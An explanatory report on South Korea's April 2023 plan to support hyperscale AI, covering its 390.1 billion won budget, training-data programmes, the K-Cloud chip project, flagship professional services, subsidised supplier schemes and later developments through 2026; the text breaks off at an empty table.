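# South Korea's April 2023 Hyperscale AI Competitiveness Enhancement Plan

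## Why the government made the plan and what it announced

The Hyperscale AI Competitiveness Enhancement Plan (초거대 AI 경쟁력 강화 방안) is a support programme for large AI models that South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced on 14 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ministry allocated 390.1 billion won to it for that year, about 300 million US dollars at the time. The plan covered training data, research, computing on Korean chips, new services and workforce training, and the ministry also promised to change rules that held the industry back. The government of Yoon Suk Yeol, who was president at the time, had published a national digital strategy in September 2022.

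### What counted as hyperscale AI

"Hyperscale AI" is the usual English for 초거대 AI, which some newspapers translate as "super-large" or "supergiant" AI. *초거대 AI 한눈에 보기* (2023), a fact book from South Korea's National Assembly Library, defines it as a large AI system or service that has a vast number of parameters and has learned from vast amounts of data to do complex work at a human level. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is commonly measured by how many it has. In practice, Koreans used the term for networks with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in June 2020 with 175 billion, marked the start of this class. Earlier models usually had parameter counts in the single-digit billions.

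"Hyperscale AI" refers to a system's size, whereas "generative AI" refers to systems that produce new text, images or sound. By 2023 many people used the two terms interchangeably, because the best generative systems ran on very large models.

Large models appealed to policymakers because a single model could be put to many uses. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go, whereas a hyperscale model can translate, summarise, converse and draft documents. A firm can also adapt it to a particular trade by fine-tuning, a further and much smaller round of training. A model that serves as the starting point for many uses is called a foundation model. The resulting industry has a few expensive models and many cheaper services built on them, and the ministry's plan had measures for both.

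### The Korean models

Naver, the country's main search company, unveiled HyperCLOVA in May 2021, and LG followed with EXAONE that December. Three other firms were at earlier or less certain stages when the plan came out. Kakao, which runs the dominant messaging app, had a language model called KoGPT and was preparing to launch it as a service in the first half of 2023. The telecoms company KT was working on Mi:dm (믿음, "trust"), and its rival SK Telecom had a service named A. (에이닷). *생성 AI 산업 생태계 현황과 과제* (유, 안 and colleagues, 2023), a report from the state-funded Software Policy & Research Institute, dates the release of Mi:dm to October 2023, half a year after the plan, and observes that only large companies were attempting models of this size because of the capital and infrastructure required.

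Later that year, firms were using the word "hyperscale" for families of models that included some far below the threshold of hundreds of billions of parameters. LG released EXAONE 2.0 in July 2023 in six versions, from 1.7 billion to 300 billion parameters. KT let researchers use a 7-billion-parameter version of Mi:dm for free while it prepared one of up to 200 billion. Naver released HyperCLOVA X, the successor to HyperCLOVA, in August but did not disclose its size.

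Officials and industry leaders emphasized that Korea was one of the few countries with hyperscale AI models, though they disagreed on how many there were. Asia Economy's *The Supergiant AI Development Consortium to Launch in April... Enhancing Technological Competitiveness*, from March 2023, calls Korea the third country to have developed one. Lee, a director at the ministry, put it among four, with the United States, China and Israel, in the slide presentation *Digital Policy Vision and Strategy for Leading Digital Korea*, and credited all five Korean firms. The National Assembly Library (국회도서관) adds Britain. The government's survey of technology levels is a firmer measure, and it put Korean AI in 2021 at 89.1 per cent of the American level, a lag of 1.3 years. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it does not show how far the gap had moved by the time the ministry wrote its plan.

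### From the 2021 dialogue to April 2023

The government was interested in hyperscale AI before ChatGPT. On 7 September 2021, under the previous president, the ministry convened the first meeting of a standing dialogue with industry on AI strategy, which focused on hyperscale AI. Koo's *Launch of 'AI High-Level Strategic Dialogue' Comprising Public and Private Representatives* lists the main members as Kakao, KT, LG Uplus, Naver, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics, together with academics and researchers. The participants discussed letting small firms and startups use the models that large Korean companies had built, with the state supplying the computing. They also discussed early trials in public services, new training data, joint research with universities, and changes to copyright, patent and privacy law. They planned to meet every six months.

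The 2023 plan repeated nearly all of this, but ChatGPT had made it more urgent. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022, and a subject for specialists became one of public interest. The National Assembly Library counted 551 references to hyperscale and generative AI in Korean news and social media in the first three quarters of 2022, and 409,336 in the same months of 2023. This rise of about 740 times exaggerates the growth of interest in the wider subject, because the search terms included "ChatGPT", which had not been released in the earlier period.

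On 26 January 2023, a committee under the prime minister approved a broad AI plan with 712.9 billion won for the year. In February, Joo, Noh and Song reported in *New Growth 4.0 Strategy 2023 Implementation Plan and Annual Roadmap* that the government would support the development of a Korean version of ChatGPT. On 8 March, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, met officials and company executives in Pangyo, the technology district south of Seoul, and said he would set out the direction of hyperscale AI policy by the end of the month. Baek, in *Gov't to reveal policy measure for hyperscale AI industry*, quotes him as calling ChatGPT "nothing new", since it came from training a hyperscale model with large amounts of data and computing power. Lee's remark played down OpenAI's achievement, but it also suggested a role for the state, which could help supply data and computing power if these were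 what mattered.

Meanwhile, on 23 March, the Korea Software Industry Association said it would launch a hyperscale AI council in April to identify legal obstacles and raise them with the government and the National Assembly. Naver Cloud and KT Cloud were to be among the participants. Asia Economy reported in its article on the council that observers still thought Korea did not have enough basic AI technology and computing power, regardless of its standing in papers and patents.

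Lee presented the plan on 14 April, two weeks after his own deadline, at a briefing on the Digital Platform Government, the Yoon administration's programme to join up public services and data on shared digital systems. The chairman of the presidential committee in charge of that programme and the head of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, appeared with him. The committee's own plan, published the same day, included a hyperscale model for government use only and a conversational assistant for citizens' enquiries and complaints. The state was therefore presenting itself as a customer for the technology as well as a supporter of its suppliers.

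### Three strands and the reasoning behind them

The ministry grouped its measures into three strands. One strand covered the technology and industrial base. The ministry would build text data for training, fund research into the known weaknesses of large models, and give small firms and universities more computing power. It would also adapt K-Cloud, an existing programme for data centres with Korean AI chips, for hyperscale AI. Another strand covered an ecosystem of applications. The ministry would sponsor services in five professional fields and in public administration, run a hyperscale AI council to encourage firms to cooperate, and train specialists and ordinary users.

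The remaining part of the plan concerned nationwide rules and culture. The ministry would look for regulations to improve, revise the treatment of personal information and intellectual property, and prepare for the technology's effects on jobs and security. Officials would get guidelines on using hyperscale AI at work. The ministry also wanted reputable outside bodies to assess the risks and performance of the services companies developed.

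The measures aimed to build the world's leading Korean-language platform, gain an early hold on markets outside the English-speaking world, and take first place worldwide in specialised applications. At the briefing, reported in Asia Economy's *Minister of Science and ICT*, Lee argued that hyperscale AI would raise the productivity of knowledge work in medicine, finance and law, and would therefore decide how competitive whole industries were. He said Korean firms should begin with Korean, the language in which they were strong, use that platform to enter non-English-speaking countries, and then compete for world leadership in particular fields. He gave the example of medicine, where he said Korea had digitised its data earlier than other countries and had built up specialist records that could be an important part of a model.

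The argument is strongest at its first step. A company with large stores of Korean text, Korean users and knowledge of Korean institutions has an advantage in serving them, and Lee claimed only that when he said "we can do better than English-based content in details related to Korea". But a foreign company could close much of the gap without setting out to build a Korean product. By November 2023 국회도서관 listed Google's chatbot Bard as better than ChatGPT in Korean and Japanese, and 유 and colleagues report that Google had trained the model behind Bard on more than 100 languages.

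Moving from Korean to other languages is harder still, since good Korean text alone does little to teach a model Arabic or Indonesian. The ministry seems to have recognised this, because its data programme included material in the languages of Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Lee did not address what a Korean firm could offer in those languages that an American or Chinese one could not. His medical example relies instead on specialist records, which need not depend on leadership in language models. But developers would have to be able to use those records lawfully, so the promised work on privacy rules was important.

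### A spending plan without legal duties

The plan was an administrative document that set out what ministries intended to build, fund, teach and review. It imposed no binding duties on companies. Kim (2023), in *S.Korea plans to make digital platform gov't based on large-scale AI*, describes the intended arrangement as led by the private sector and supported by the government. The fact book from the National Assembly Library (국회도서관) lists the plan under strategy and vision, separately from its section on rules and regulation. It mentions no statutory basis for the plan, whereas the government's basic plan for the data industry, approved in January 2023, is required by statute every three years.

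Binding duties would have had to come from the National Assembly, which had not finished its AI legislation. A December 2022 bill would have required prior notice to users when a product or service relied on AI in a high-risk area. A subcommittee combined it with other proposals into a single text in February 2023, but the fact book still listed AI bills before the Assembly that November. When the ministry spoke in April of outside assessment for companies' services, it hoped to promote the practice but had no AI statute with which to compel firms to submit to it.

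### How to read the 390.1 billion won

Asia Economy's *Government Invests 390.1 Billion Won in Super Large AI to Foster Future* gives the sum as investment for 2023, and 국회도서관 describes it as a start. Several of the plan's targets run to 2027, but neither account gives a total for the whole period or shows how much of the 390.1 billion won went to data, chips or training. The plan's budget was about 15 per cent of the roughly 2.6 trillion won that the research firm IDC Korea expected the domestic AI market to bring in in 2023.

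A large part of the 390.1 billion won seems to have been money the government had already budgeted, now grouped under a more topical heading. In January the government had assigned 712.9 billion won to ten core AI projects for 2023, Oh reported in *Government to Invest 710 Billion Won to Lead 'Nationwide AI Normalization'*. That plan included 280.5 billion won for new training data and for AI infrastructure such as very large models, and it also promoted K-Cloud. The April plan covered many of the same areas. Korea's budget year is the calendar year, so the ministry announced its figure more than three months into the year it was meant to fund. That the money was already budgeted is an inference, since no published reconciliation of the two figures has come to light. But adding them to get 1.1 trillion won for 2023 probably counts some of the same projects twice.

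Sums that cover longer periods also cause confusion. Asia Economy mentions 265.5 billion won for basic research alongside the 390.1 billion, but the 265.5 billion covers the five years from 2022 to 2026, and the research was under way before the plan existed. K-Cloud's funding also spans several years. It was to receive 826.2 billion won between 2023 and 2030, about 100 billion of it in the first year, according to Oh's *Ministry of Science and ICT Accelerates 'K-Cloud' with 100 Billion Won*.

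| Announced sum (won) | Period | Purpose | Average per year (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390.1 billion | 2023 | The April plan | 390.1 billion |
| 712.9 billion | 2023 | Ten core AI projects, announced in January | 712.9 billion |
| 265.5 billion | 2022–2026 | Basic research on deep learning | 53.1 billion |
| 826.2 billion | 2023–2030 | K-Cloud | 103.3 billion |

Adding the last two sums to the 390.1 billion won would combine one year's spending with five and eight years' worth, and would credit the plan with programmes that began before it. It might also count some money twice, because the 390.1 billion may already include the 2023 instalments for research and K-Cloud, perhaps 150 billion won together. If it does, more than a third of the 390.1 billion went to work that would have gone ahead without the plan.

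## Data, research and computing for model developers

### Training data

The ministry's most precise targets were for data. By 2027, it planned to fund 200 kinds of specialised training data, chosen based on industry demand, and 130 kinds of corpora (structured collections of text or speech) to improve models' Korean. The specialised data would include material in Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern languages.

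Press accounts conflict on how much text this meant. The subheading of Kim's article gives 1.5 million books, but the body gives 150,000, as does Asia Economy. The smaller figure is almost certainly right. Koreans count large numbers in units of ten thousand and write 150,000 as "15 ten-thousands", so a translator can easily add a zero. In both articles, the figure covers the 200 specialised sets, not the corpora.

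For a large model, 150,000 books is not much. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at a generous 200,000 tokens a book, the total is 30 billion. The five teams in the state's later model-building contest collected 1.56 trillion tokens, about fifty times as much, according to MLex's *South Korea to open massive AI development data used in national contest* (2026). The ministry's 200 datasets therefore could not have been most of what a Korean model learned from. They were better suited to fine-tuning and testing, where a modest number of good examples from law or medicine can make a difference.

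### From a survey of demand to AI Hub

The data programme predates the plan. Since 2017, the ministry and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), the public body that carries out many of its data programmes, have released training data through a website called AI Hub. Jo reports in *Starting Tomorrow* that in 2021 the ministry budgeted 292.5 billion won for 150 new kinds of data and aimed to have 1,300 kinds by 2025. The ministry chose the field of most projects in advance and invited companies and institutions to bid for them as consortia. The winners built the data, which went onto AI Hub after a quality check.

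That year's contracts also served to create jobs during the pandemic. A winning consortium had to employ at least 2.4 people directly for every 100 million won it received, and consortia scored higher if they let ordinary citizens do some of the work online. Such rules suit labelling photographs better than writing expert legal or medical text, which language models would later need more.

A set of school mathematics data from 2023 followed the usual sequence. NIA first surveyed demand from 4 to 17 October 2022, inviting proposals by online questionnaire or email, from which it would choose and plan candidates for the following year (*’23년 인공지능 학습용 데이터 구축 사업 신규 과제 수요조사 안내*, 2022). The education company Daekyo joined the programme in July 2023 as leader of a consortium and finished in March 2024. The consortium produced about 300,000 items, including maths problems with answers and images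 of learners' handwritten working, according to Asia Economy's *Daekyo Completes 'AI Training Data Construction Project'*. A developer could use this material to build a tutor that follows a pupil's steps. The ministry released the 2020 sets in the first half of 2021, so Daekyo's would have been due on AI Hub in 2024, though its release is unconfirmed.

The survey for that round closed six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and six months before the ministry announced its plan. By November 2024 the programme had a new name, and NIA asked for ideas for "hyperscale AI training data" in its *2025년 초거대 AI 학습용 데이터 구축 사업 신규 과제 수요조사 안내* (2024), but it still collected them in the same way and for the same purpose. The ministry seems to have redirected an existing programme towards language models instead of starting a new one.

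Developers received finished datasets, so they did not have to commission their own. *AI Hub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the intended users as researchers, small firms, startups and university students. They can download most datasets or access them through an API, but must use a secure "Safe Zone" for restricted ones.

It is unclear how many of the 200 sets and 130 corpora the government had released by 2025 or 2026. NIA reports that more than 600 kinds of data have been opened since 2017, but it does not separate out the data made under the plan. DigitalToday reports that the ministry counted 691 AI Hub datasets built through 2022, a figure that excludes the plan's data.

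In 2026 the ministry had all 691 of its older datasets reviewed and chose 30 to rework for 3 billion won, half of them for language models and half for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Contractors would add reasoning steps to the language data so that models could learn how to weigh evidence and check for errors, as well as learn the answers. The work would cost about 100 million won per dataset, compared with an average of nearly 2 billion won for new datasets in 2021. The ministry presented this as good value, and it probably was, but the need for rework also shows how quickly training data becomes outdated. Data that contained only questions and answers became less useful once developers wanted models to reason.

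In June 2025 the ministry also asked public and private organisations to offer their existing data to the teams in its new model-building project, according to Asia Economy's *"Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI"... Government Seeks Public-Private Data Providers*. NIA would sign agreements with the data owners and the developers, and the state would help to pay for processing and for some copyrighted works. This let developers ask for the data they needed, whereas AI Hub offered datasets chosen from a survey taken a year or more earlier.

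### Research on the weaknesses of large models

The 265.5 billion won for basic research, spread over 2022 to 2026, was meant to improve the learning ability and reliability of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks and underlies modern AI. *AI-반도체 이니셔티브* (2024), the government's strategy for AI and chips, describes existing state research on the limits of deep learning, in which scientists were working on systems that learn from little data, reason from common sense, keep learning from new experience and explain their decisions.

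ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, has a project that matches the programme in dates and subject, although its link to the 265.5 billion won is not certain. The project, *스스로 학습역량을 인지하고 활용하여 적정한 결과를 제공하는 인공지능 기술개발*, runs from April 2022 to December 2026 and aims to develop AI that can judge its own competence. Its 2022 papers include studies of lip reading, mathematical optimisation and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Model developers could read these papers like anyone else, but such research takes a long time to reach a commercial language model, if it ever does.

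The ministry's April 2023 plan added research on two faults familiar to ChatGPT users. A model can give outdated answers because its knowledge ends with its training text, and it can state falsehoods fluently because it has learned to produce likely text, which is not always true. The ministry also promised research on logical reasoning (especially about cause and effect), on filtering out bias, and on making models smaller and more efficient.

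Some of this work was slow to begin. In April 2024 the government set a target of developing models one-tenth the size of a hyperscale model, with half the power use and at least 98 per cent of the performance, and scheduled the research to start in 2026. LG had already released its smallest EXAONE model in 2023.

Another project was due to start in 2023. Daum News' *S. Korea to invest $364 mn in AI-driven tech projects* reports that in June of that year the ministry said it had merged the project into a five-year, 480 billion won programme that would begin in 2025. The Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP), which manages the ministry's research grants, was to run the programme. Officials had studied about 700 cases from industry and universities and picked 120 tasks in fields such as health, transport, finance, energy and manufacturing. They hoped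 to gain a commanding lead in at least 12. Each task would pair specialists in the field with AI researchers for three years and receive up to 2 billion won a year. In battery design, for instance, AI could simulate different electrolytes and save much of the time spent on testing.

The budget was too small to fund all 120 tasks at the maximum rate of 2 billion won a year for three years, which would have come to 720 billion won. The purpose had also shifted somewhat away from addressing the weaknesses of large models, and a battery maker stood to gain more from the new programme than Naver or KT did.

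The programme still had to pass a preliminary feasibility study, which large state projects need before they receive a budget, and there is no sign of the outcome. In April 2025, IITP chose 610 institutions for 140 new research projects worth 164.3 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *IITP kicks off 2025 ICT R&D projects for AI, digital transformation* (2025). Under another ministry project that year, a consortium led by the company Ernest AI could receive up to 40.15 billion won through 2028 for research on general-purpose AI, according to Venture Square's article on the award. Neither has a known connection to the 480 billion won. The ministry may have dropped the programme, renamed it or divided it up.

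### K-Cloud

For computing, the ministry relied mainly on K-Cloud, which had a budget of 826.2 billion won for 2023 to 2030 and was to develop Korean AI chips in three stages. The first stage would use neural processing units (NPUs), processors designed for the arithmetic of AI, which Korean startups were beginning to sell. The second and third would use low-power and then ultra-low-power versions of processing-in-memory, a design that does calculations inside the memory chip to use less energy moving data.

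The first stage was to cost about 100 billion won through 2025. According to Oh's article on K-Cloud, about 13 billion of the 37.6 billion won on offer in 2023 was for two data-centre projects, while some 18 billion, nearly half, went to AI vouchers and cloud software development. Cloud companies had to lead the data-centre bids, and each bid had to include at least two cloud firms, two chip firms and two AI service firms. This gave the chip makers the first customer they needed for their new processors.

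In June 2023 the ministry named the participants and doubled the planned capacity to 39.9 petaflops, as Asia Economy's *Government Launches 'K-Cloud Project' in Full Swing* reports. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. FuriosaAI, Rebellions and Sapeon Korea would supply the chips, and Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud would install them, with NHN Cloud taking more than half the capacity.

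By December, the Naver Cloud-led consortium for one of the two projects had built 1.1 petaflops of computing capacity. This met its first-year target but was less than 6 per cent of the 19.95 petaflops it had promised by November 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Consortium "Successfully Completed AI Semiconductor Farm Construction"*. It had also tested one surveillance service. About four-fifths of the construction was due in the second year, and it is unknown whether the consortium reached its final target.

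Even at the full 39.9 petaflops, the planned data centres would have matched only about 40 H100s on paper. The H100, the Nvidia GPU that developers most wanted in 2023, performs about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training. The comparison is rough because makers quote speeds at different levels of precision, but the order of magnitude is clear. Korea had about 2,000 H100s in 2023, while Meta and Microsoft had 150,000 each, according to the government's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), which describes the country's computing power as far too scarce for developing high-performance models.

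### Training a model and running it

The type of chip was a bigger obstacle than the number of chips. To train a language model, a computer predicts the next token in a text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Running the finished model, called inference, requires only the prediction step. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about two.

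Training also requires far more memory and communication between chips than running a finished model. The chips must store pending adjustments to the parameters as well as the parameters themselves, and for a large model, hundreds or thousands of chips must exchange results continually for weeks. When a model is only answering questions, its parameters stay fixed, less precise numbers are often enough, and servers can work independently of one another. A chip designed only for this work can therefore be cheaper and use less power. The Korean startups designed chips of this kind, which could help a firm serve users with a model it already had but not train one.

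Asia Economy's *KT Cloud Builds Massive AI Training GPU Infrastructure... Full-Scale Market Entry* reports that in October 2022 KT was obtaining GPU computing, including Nvidia equipment, to train its large model on time, while also working with Rebellions on Korean chips. Under K-Cloud, KT planned to test whether Mi:dm could run commercially on Korean processors. In June 2023 its cloud subsidiary began renting out Rebellions' Atom chip for language and image processing. KED Global's *KT to build hyperscale AI cloud infrastructure* describes such chips as faster and cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs, with lower power consumption.

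The test results behind such claims were good but narrow. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Atom ran a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as Nvidia's A2 and T4 and a Qualcomm chip, while using at most 60 watts, according to Asia Economy's *KT Cloud Commercializes 'Cloud-Based NPU Infrastructure'*. The A2 and T4 are small inference processors, unsuited to training a hyperscale model. The test's language model, BERT-Large, has about 340 million parameters, roughly one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

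### The dispute over Korean chips

Alongside the data-centre trials, the ministry had proposed a K-Cloud technology project worth 940.5 billion won to develop hardware and software for data centres full of Korean chips. Compared with the best GPU centres, these were to use a tenth of the energy for inference and be twice as efficient at training. The ministry lost more than half of the requested budget because it lacked a training chip. In June 2024 a government committee approved 403.1 billion won for 2025 to 2030, as Asia Economy's *K-Cloud Project Utilizing Korean AI Semiconductors Passes Preliminary Feasibility Study* (2024) reports.

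The reasons became public in March 2025, in Asia Economy's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"...57% Budget Cut for Domestic AI Semiconductor Project*. Reviewers at KISTEP, the institute that evaluates state research projects, found that the ministry had set a target for training without a plan to secure chips capable of it. They saw little evidence that the newest processors from Rebellions and FuriosaAI would be adequate. Samsung and SK Hynix were still testing the processing-in-memory chips for the later stages. Private funding was also a problem, because 63 companies had sent letters of intent to take part but none had committed a specific amount.

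Critics disagreed about the remedy. Cho Sung-bae, a computer scientist at Yonsei University, thought it unrealistic to build a competitive data centre from Korean chips alone and wanted the state to make it easier for startups to develop chips for training. Cho Hyungkeun of Moreh, which makes AI computing software, said the state should first fund the software that connects chips to applications. Asia Economy's *[To the New President] 100 Trillion Won for AI Investment* quotes him in June 2025 alongside a survey in which seven in ten Korean AI companies had no plan to adopt NPUs and 23.8 per cent were considering it. His company would gain from that policy, but developers' reliance on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, supports his point. They have written their programs for it, and a firm that changes chips may have to rewrite and retest its code.

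The government's case for Korean chips rested on power use, price and dependence on one supplier. In its 2024 strategy, it cited a forecast that data centres' electricity use worldwide could more than double between 2022 and 2026, to as much as 1,050 terawatt-hours. An Nvidia H100 cost an estimated 25,000 to 40,000 dollars and was hard to get, and Nvidia had about 80 per cent of the market for GPUs in AI servers. The strategy also included a forecast that inference would account for 78 per cent of the AI chip market in 2025. If so, Korean startups had picked the larger market by focusing on inference, which was also easier to enter. This was a sound argument for an industrial policy on chips, but it did little for companies trying to train models in 2023, and the ministry had presented K-Cloud as help for them too.

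The government kept supporting Korean AI chips but changed its methods. In April 2025, officials said in the government's *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025) that Korean chips could make up as much as half of a planned national computing centre by 2030. In May, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *2025년도 과학기술정보통신부 『AI반도체 조기 상용화 및 AX 실증지원』사업 통합 공고* (2025) offered 32.2 billion won for large trials with services already on the market, in place of small technical tests. In August, the ministry exempted a Korean AI chip project from the kind of feasibility study that had cut K-Cloud's budget, according to Asia Economy's *Four Regional AI Transformation and Demonstration Projects Included* (2025). The exemption saved time but removed the check that had revealed the missing training chips.

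The ministry spent more than 250 billion won on Korean AI chips in 2025 and supported 26 products from 16 companies, as Asia Economy's *First Public Release of Domestic NPU Performance Indicator* (2025) reports. Buyers had long lacked figures on how the chips perform in real services, and that December chip makers and cloud firms launched K-Perf, a common measure of this performance.

By 2026 Korean AI chips could run very large models. Edaily reports that in July Rebellions ran A.X K1, SK Telecom's model with more than 500 billion parameters, on a single server. Rebellions says the server is about as efficient as leading GPU servers. The chipmakers were also finding customers. *Korean NPU makers seek track records ahead of potential IPOs* (Nam, 2026) reports that Rebellions had revenue of 32 billion won in 2025 and was to equip public surveillance centres in Ulsan and South Gyeongsang Province,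 while FuriosaAI agreed to supply 1,800 processors to a data centre in Sweden. In both cases the chips are for inference, which means running models that have already been trained.

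## Getting the models used, training people and changing the rules

Under the plan, the government also had to find users for the Korean models. The ministry sponsored services for professionals and paid costs for organisations that tried a Korean supplier's model. The government looked for ways to use the models in its own offices.

### The five flagship projects

The ministry chose law, medicine, psychological counselling, culture and the arts, and academic research for its flagship projects, which the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) ran. Asia Business Daily reported that the projects were meant to help experts with their work. For the academic project, Naver Cloud supplied HyperCLOVA X and servers to a consortium led by the software company VitaSoft, according to the newspaper's *Naver Cloud Selected Consecutively for 'Super Large AI' Project*. The consortium included research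 institutes at Hallym and Inha universities and was to run until 2025.

NIPA published its call for proposals for the counselling project in April 2024, a year after the plan. Korea had the highest suicide rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and too few mental health professionals. It had 1,695 psychologists in 2020 and would have needed 9,900 to match the OECD average. NIPA wanted tools for depression, anxiety disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with versions suited to different ages.

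Each of the two tracks had one winner. The public track offered up to 4 billion won a year for four years, or up to 16 billion in all. Its service would screen people through questionnaires, everyday conversation with a chatbot, and readings such as heart rate from a watch or phone. It would then summarise the results and advise users whether to see a doctor. The other track offered half as much for a tool that would analyse a client's condition for counsellors and suggest a direction for the sessions. NIPA could change or stop the funding after each yearly review.

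The state would cover up to 75 per cent of a small firm's costs, 70 per cent of a mid-sized firm's and 50 per cent of a large firm's, and all of a university's. Companies could contribute most of their share as staff time and equipment. A large company with costs of 1 billion won would have to contribute at least 500 million, but only 75 million of that in cash.

Only Korean companies and institutions were eligible. Each consortium needed a lead company with experience in digital health or large models, a data or AI firm, a medical institution, a non-profit body such as a university or professional association, and a counselling or mental health centre that could supply data and host trials. The partners' data mattered because NIPA did not let consortia buy data with project money.

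About seven outside experts would score each proposal out of 100. The consortium's skills and organisation counted for 30 points, and its plans for trials and for bringing the service to market counted for another 30. The technology and the business prospects counted for 15 points each. NIPA's scoring therefore favoured a group that could get a product into clinics and onto phones over one with the most inventive model.

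KT won the public track. In September 2024 it announced a consortium with Hanyang University and its hospital, a public mental health centre in Seoul's Seongdong district, two associations that work to prevent suicide and abuse, and the data company SelectStar. Asia Business Daily's *KT Launches Mega AI Mental Health Care Business* describes a platform with a chatbot, an emotion diary and surveys. Users would get meditation exercises, games or webtoons to suit their answers, and people at high risk would get the names of counselling centres or clinics near home. The flagship money extended work on mental health technology that KT and Hanyang had been doing since January under another of the ministry's projects.

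KT planned to begin trials with employees of local governments and public institutions before opening the service to everyone. No results from these trials have been found, and it is unclear who won the track for counsellors. The project runs until the end of 2027. The most important result is whether the service finds people at risk earlier than a standard questionnaire would, which will be hard to judge from usage figures.

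### The supplier scheme

The ministry moved faster for organisations that wanted to use models others had already built. In June 2023, less than two months after the plan, the ministry and NIA approved four suppliers: KT, Naver, maum.ai and a company that *KT, Naver chosen as suppliers of S.Korea's hyperscale AI project* (KED Global, 2023) calls AiV.ai. They also selected 124 small firms, startups and public institutions to use the suppliers' models.

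NIA matched recipients with suppliers, helping each recipient compare the models' features and services before choosing one. The recipient then got advice on planning its service and preparing its data, along with training for its staff. The state paid for the advice, the training and the use of the supplier's platform. KT, for example, was to provide chatbots and summaries of information. A small firm could thus find out whether a language model was useful to it without first paying for a trial, and the supplier gained a customer that might later pay in full.

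The two English accounts of the scheme differ in details. Asia Business Daily's *[Special Stock] MaeumAI, a Mega AI Operator with Naver, KT, and Others* reports 125 recipients and names the fourth supplier as Vibe Company. Vibe Company, which also writes its name as VAIV, is almost certainly the same firm as AiV.ai. SK Telecom, LG and Kakao did not apply, so only two of the five large Korean developers took part.

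KED Global's figures for the models are a more serious problem. The outlet lists KT's model at 2 billion parameters and Naver's HyperCLOVA X at 2.4 billion, which would make both far smaller than GPT-3. The firms' own figures are about a hundred times larger. Naver put the original HyperCLOVA at 204 billion, and KT's research group had planned since 2021 to build models with over 200 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT-led 'AI One Team' Develops Massive AI... Also Utilized in Giga Genie*.

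The cause is probably the Korean unit *eok* (억), which means 100 million. Two hundred billion is 2,000 *eok*, and a translator who took *eok* for "million" would get 2 billion. The same mistake turns 204 billion into 2.04 billion, and dropping the zero gives 2.4 billion. The corrected number is the size of HyperCLOVA, not HyperCLOVA X, whose size Naver did not disclose. Naver also claimed to have trained its model on 6,500 times as much Korean text as GPT-3, whose training data included very little Korean. The article applies that figure to all training data, which cannot be right, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens and 6,500 times that is roughly 2 quadrillion.

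An NIA official told KED Global that all four companies' models were ready for use in services. That was a generous assessment in June 2023, since neither HyperCLOVA X nor Mi:dm had been released. The scheme was not limited to Korean models, because Maum.ai's platform also let customers build chatbots linked to ChatGPT.

NIA ran another round in 2024, in which 36 organisations chose Naver Cloud. They received advice, a small trial to test the idea, and help tuning the result. Both rounds would be best judged by how many recipients kept paying after the subsidy ended, but no such count has come to light. The state has continued to subsidise customers, and Digital Today reports that the ministry's 2026 AI voucher programme lets a small business spend up to 200 million won on AI from an approved supplier.

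The ministry also hoped the models would help the wider software industry grow. According to Kim, the government aimed by 2026 to have 10,000 companies selling software as a service, which customers rent over the internet.

### Use inside government

In September 2023 the committee for the Digital Platform Government presented a proposed budget of 926.2 billion won for 2024, more than double the previous year's. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation* reports that 11 billion won of it was for services that used private companies' hyperscale models. This was little more than 1 per cent of the total. The largest item, moving old government systems to the cloud, was to receive 75.8 billion won.

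The committee planned to use the 11 billion won to help public bodies develop 100 new services. NIA's 2024 programme selected eight. Naver Cloud worked on three of them. In one, for the Seoul fire service, AI would analyse building plans for firefighters and show citizens what fire safety equipment a building needed. Another would combine HyperCLOVA X with the Rural Development Administration's data to advise young farmers. The committee may have meant to spread the 100 services over several years, but at eight a year they would take more than a decade.

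The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* ranks Korea first among 33 countries for AI in government, with a score of 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. The score is weak evidence about the plan because it comes from the 2023 edition of an index whose survey the OECD dates to 2022, before the plan existed and before ChatGPT had affected work in Korean offices. The index also counts strategies, oversight bodies and other preparations, not only actual use.

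In a later OECD survey of 13 Korean public bodies, eight used AI in their internal work, and eight used it in services or policymaking. None used it for financial management, procurement or fraud prevention. Elsewhere in government, the OECD found a system that summarises statements from workers and employers for labour inspectors, and a chatbot that helps patent examiners with the law and grounds for rejection. A tool for writing procurement documents cut preparation time by 70 per cent.

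These are plausible uses for a language model, but it is hard to tell how many run on Korean models. Korea has no complete public register of its government's AI systems, whereas the United States requires agencies to update an inventory at least once a year. The Korean government also taught its staff to use an American service. In 2023, while the government was paying others to try Korean services, the interior ministry issued a guide to using ChatGPT safely, with sample prompts for drafting, translation and spreadsheets.

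### "AI for everyone"

In August 2026 the ministry extended the idea to the whole population. It selected consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants to run "AI for everyone" (모두의 AI, also translated "AI for All"), a free service with no limit on use. The operators must offer a general chatbot and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making a booking. They must use other companies' models as well as their own, according to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. At least half of the AI has to be Korean, and foreign models are strictly limited, as Han (2026) reports in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of "AI for Everyone"*.

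| Lead company | Models announced in August 2026 | Main ways to reach the service |
|---|---|---|
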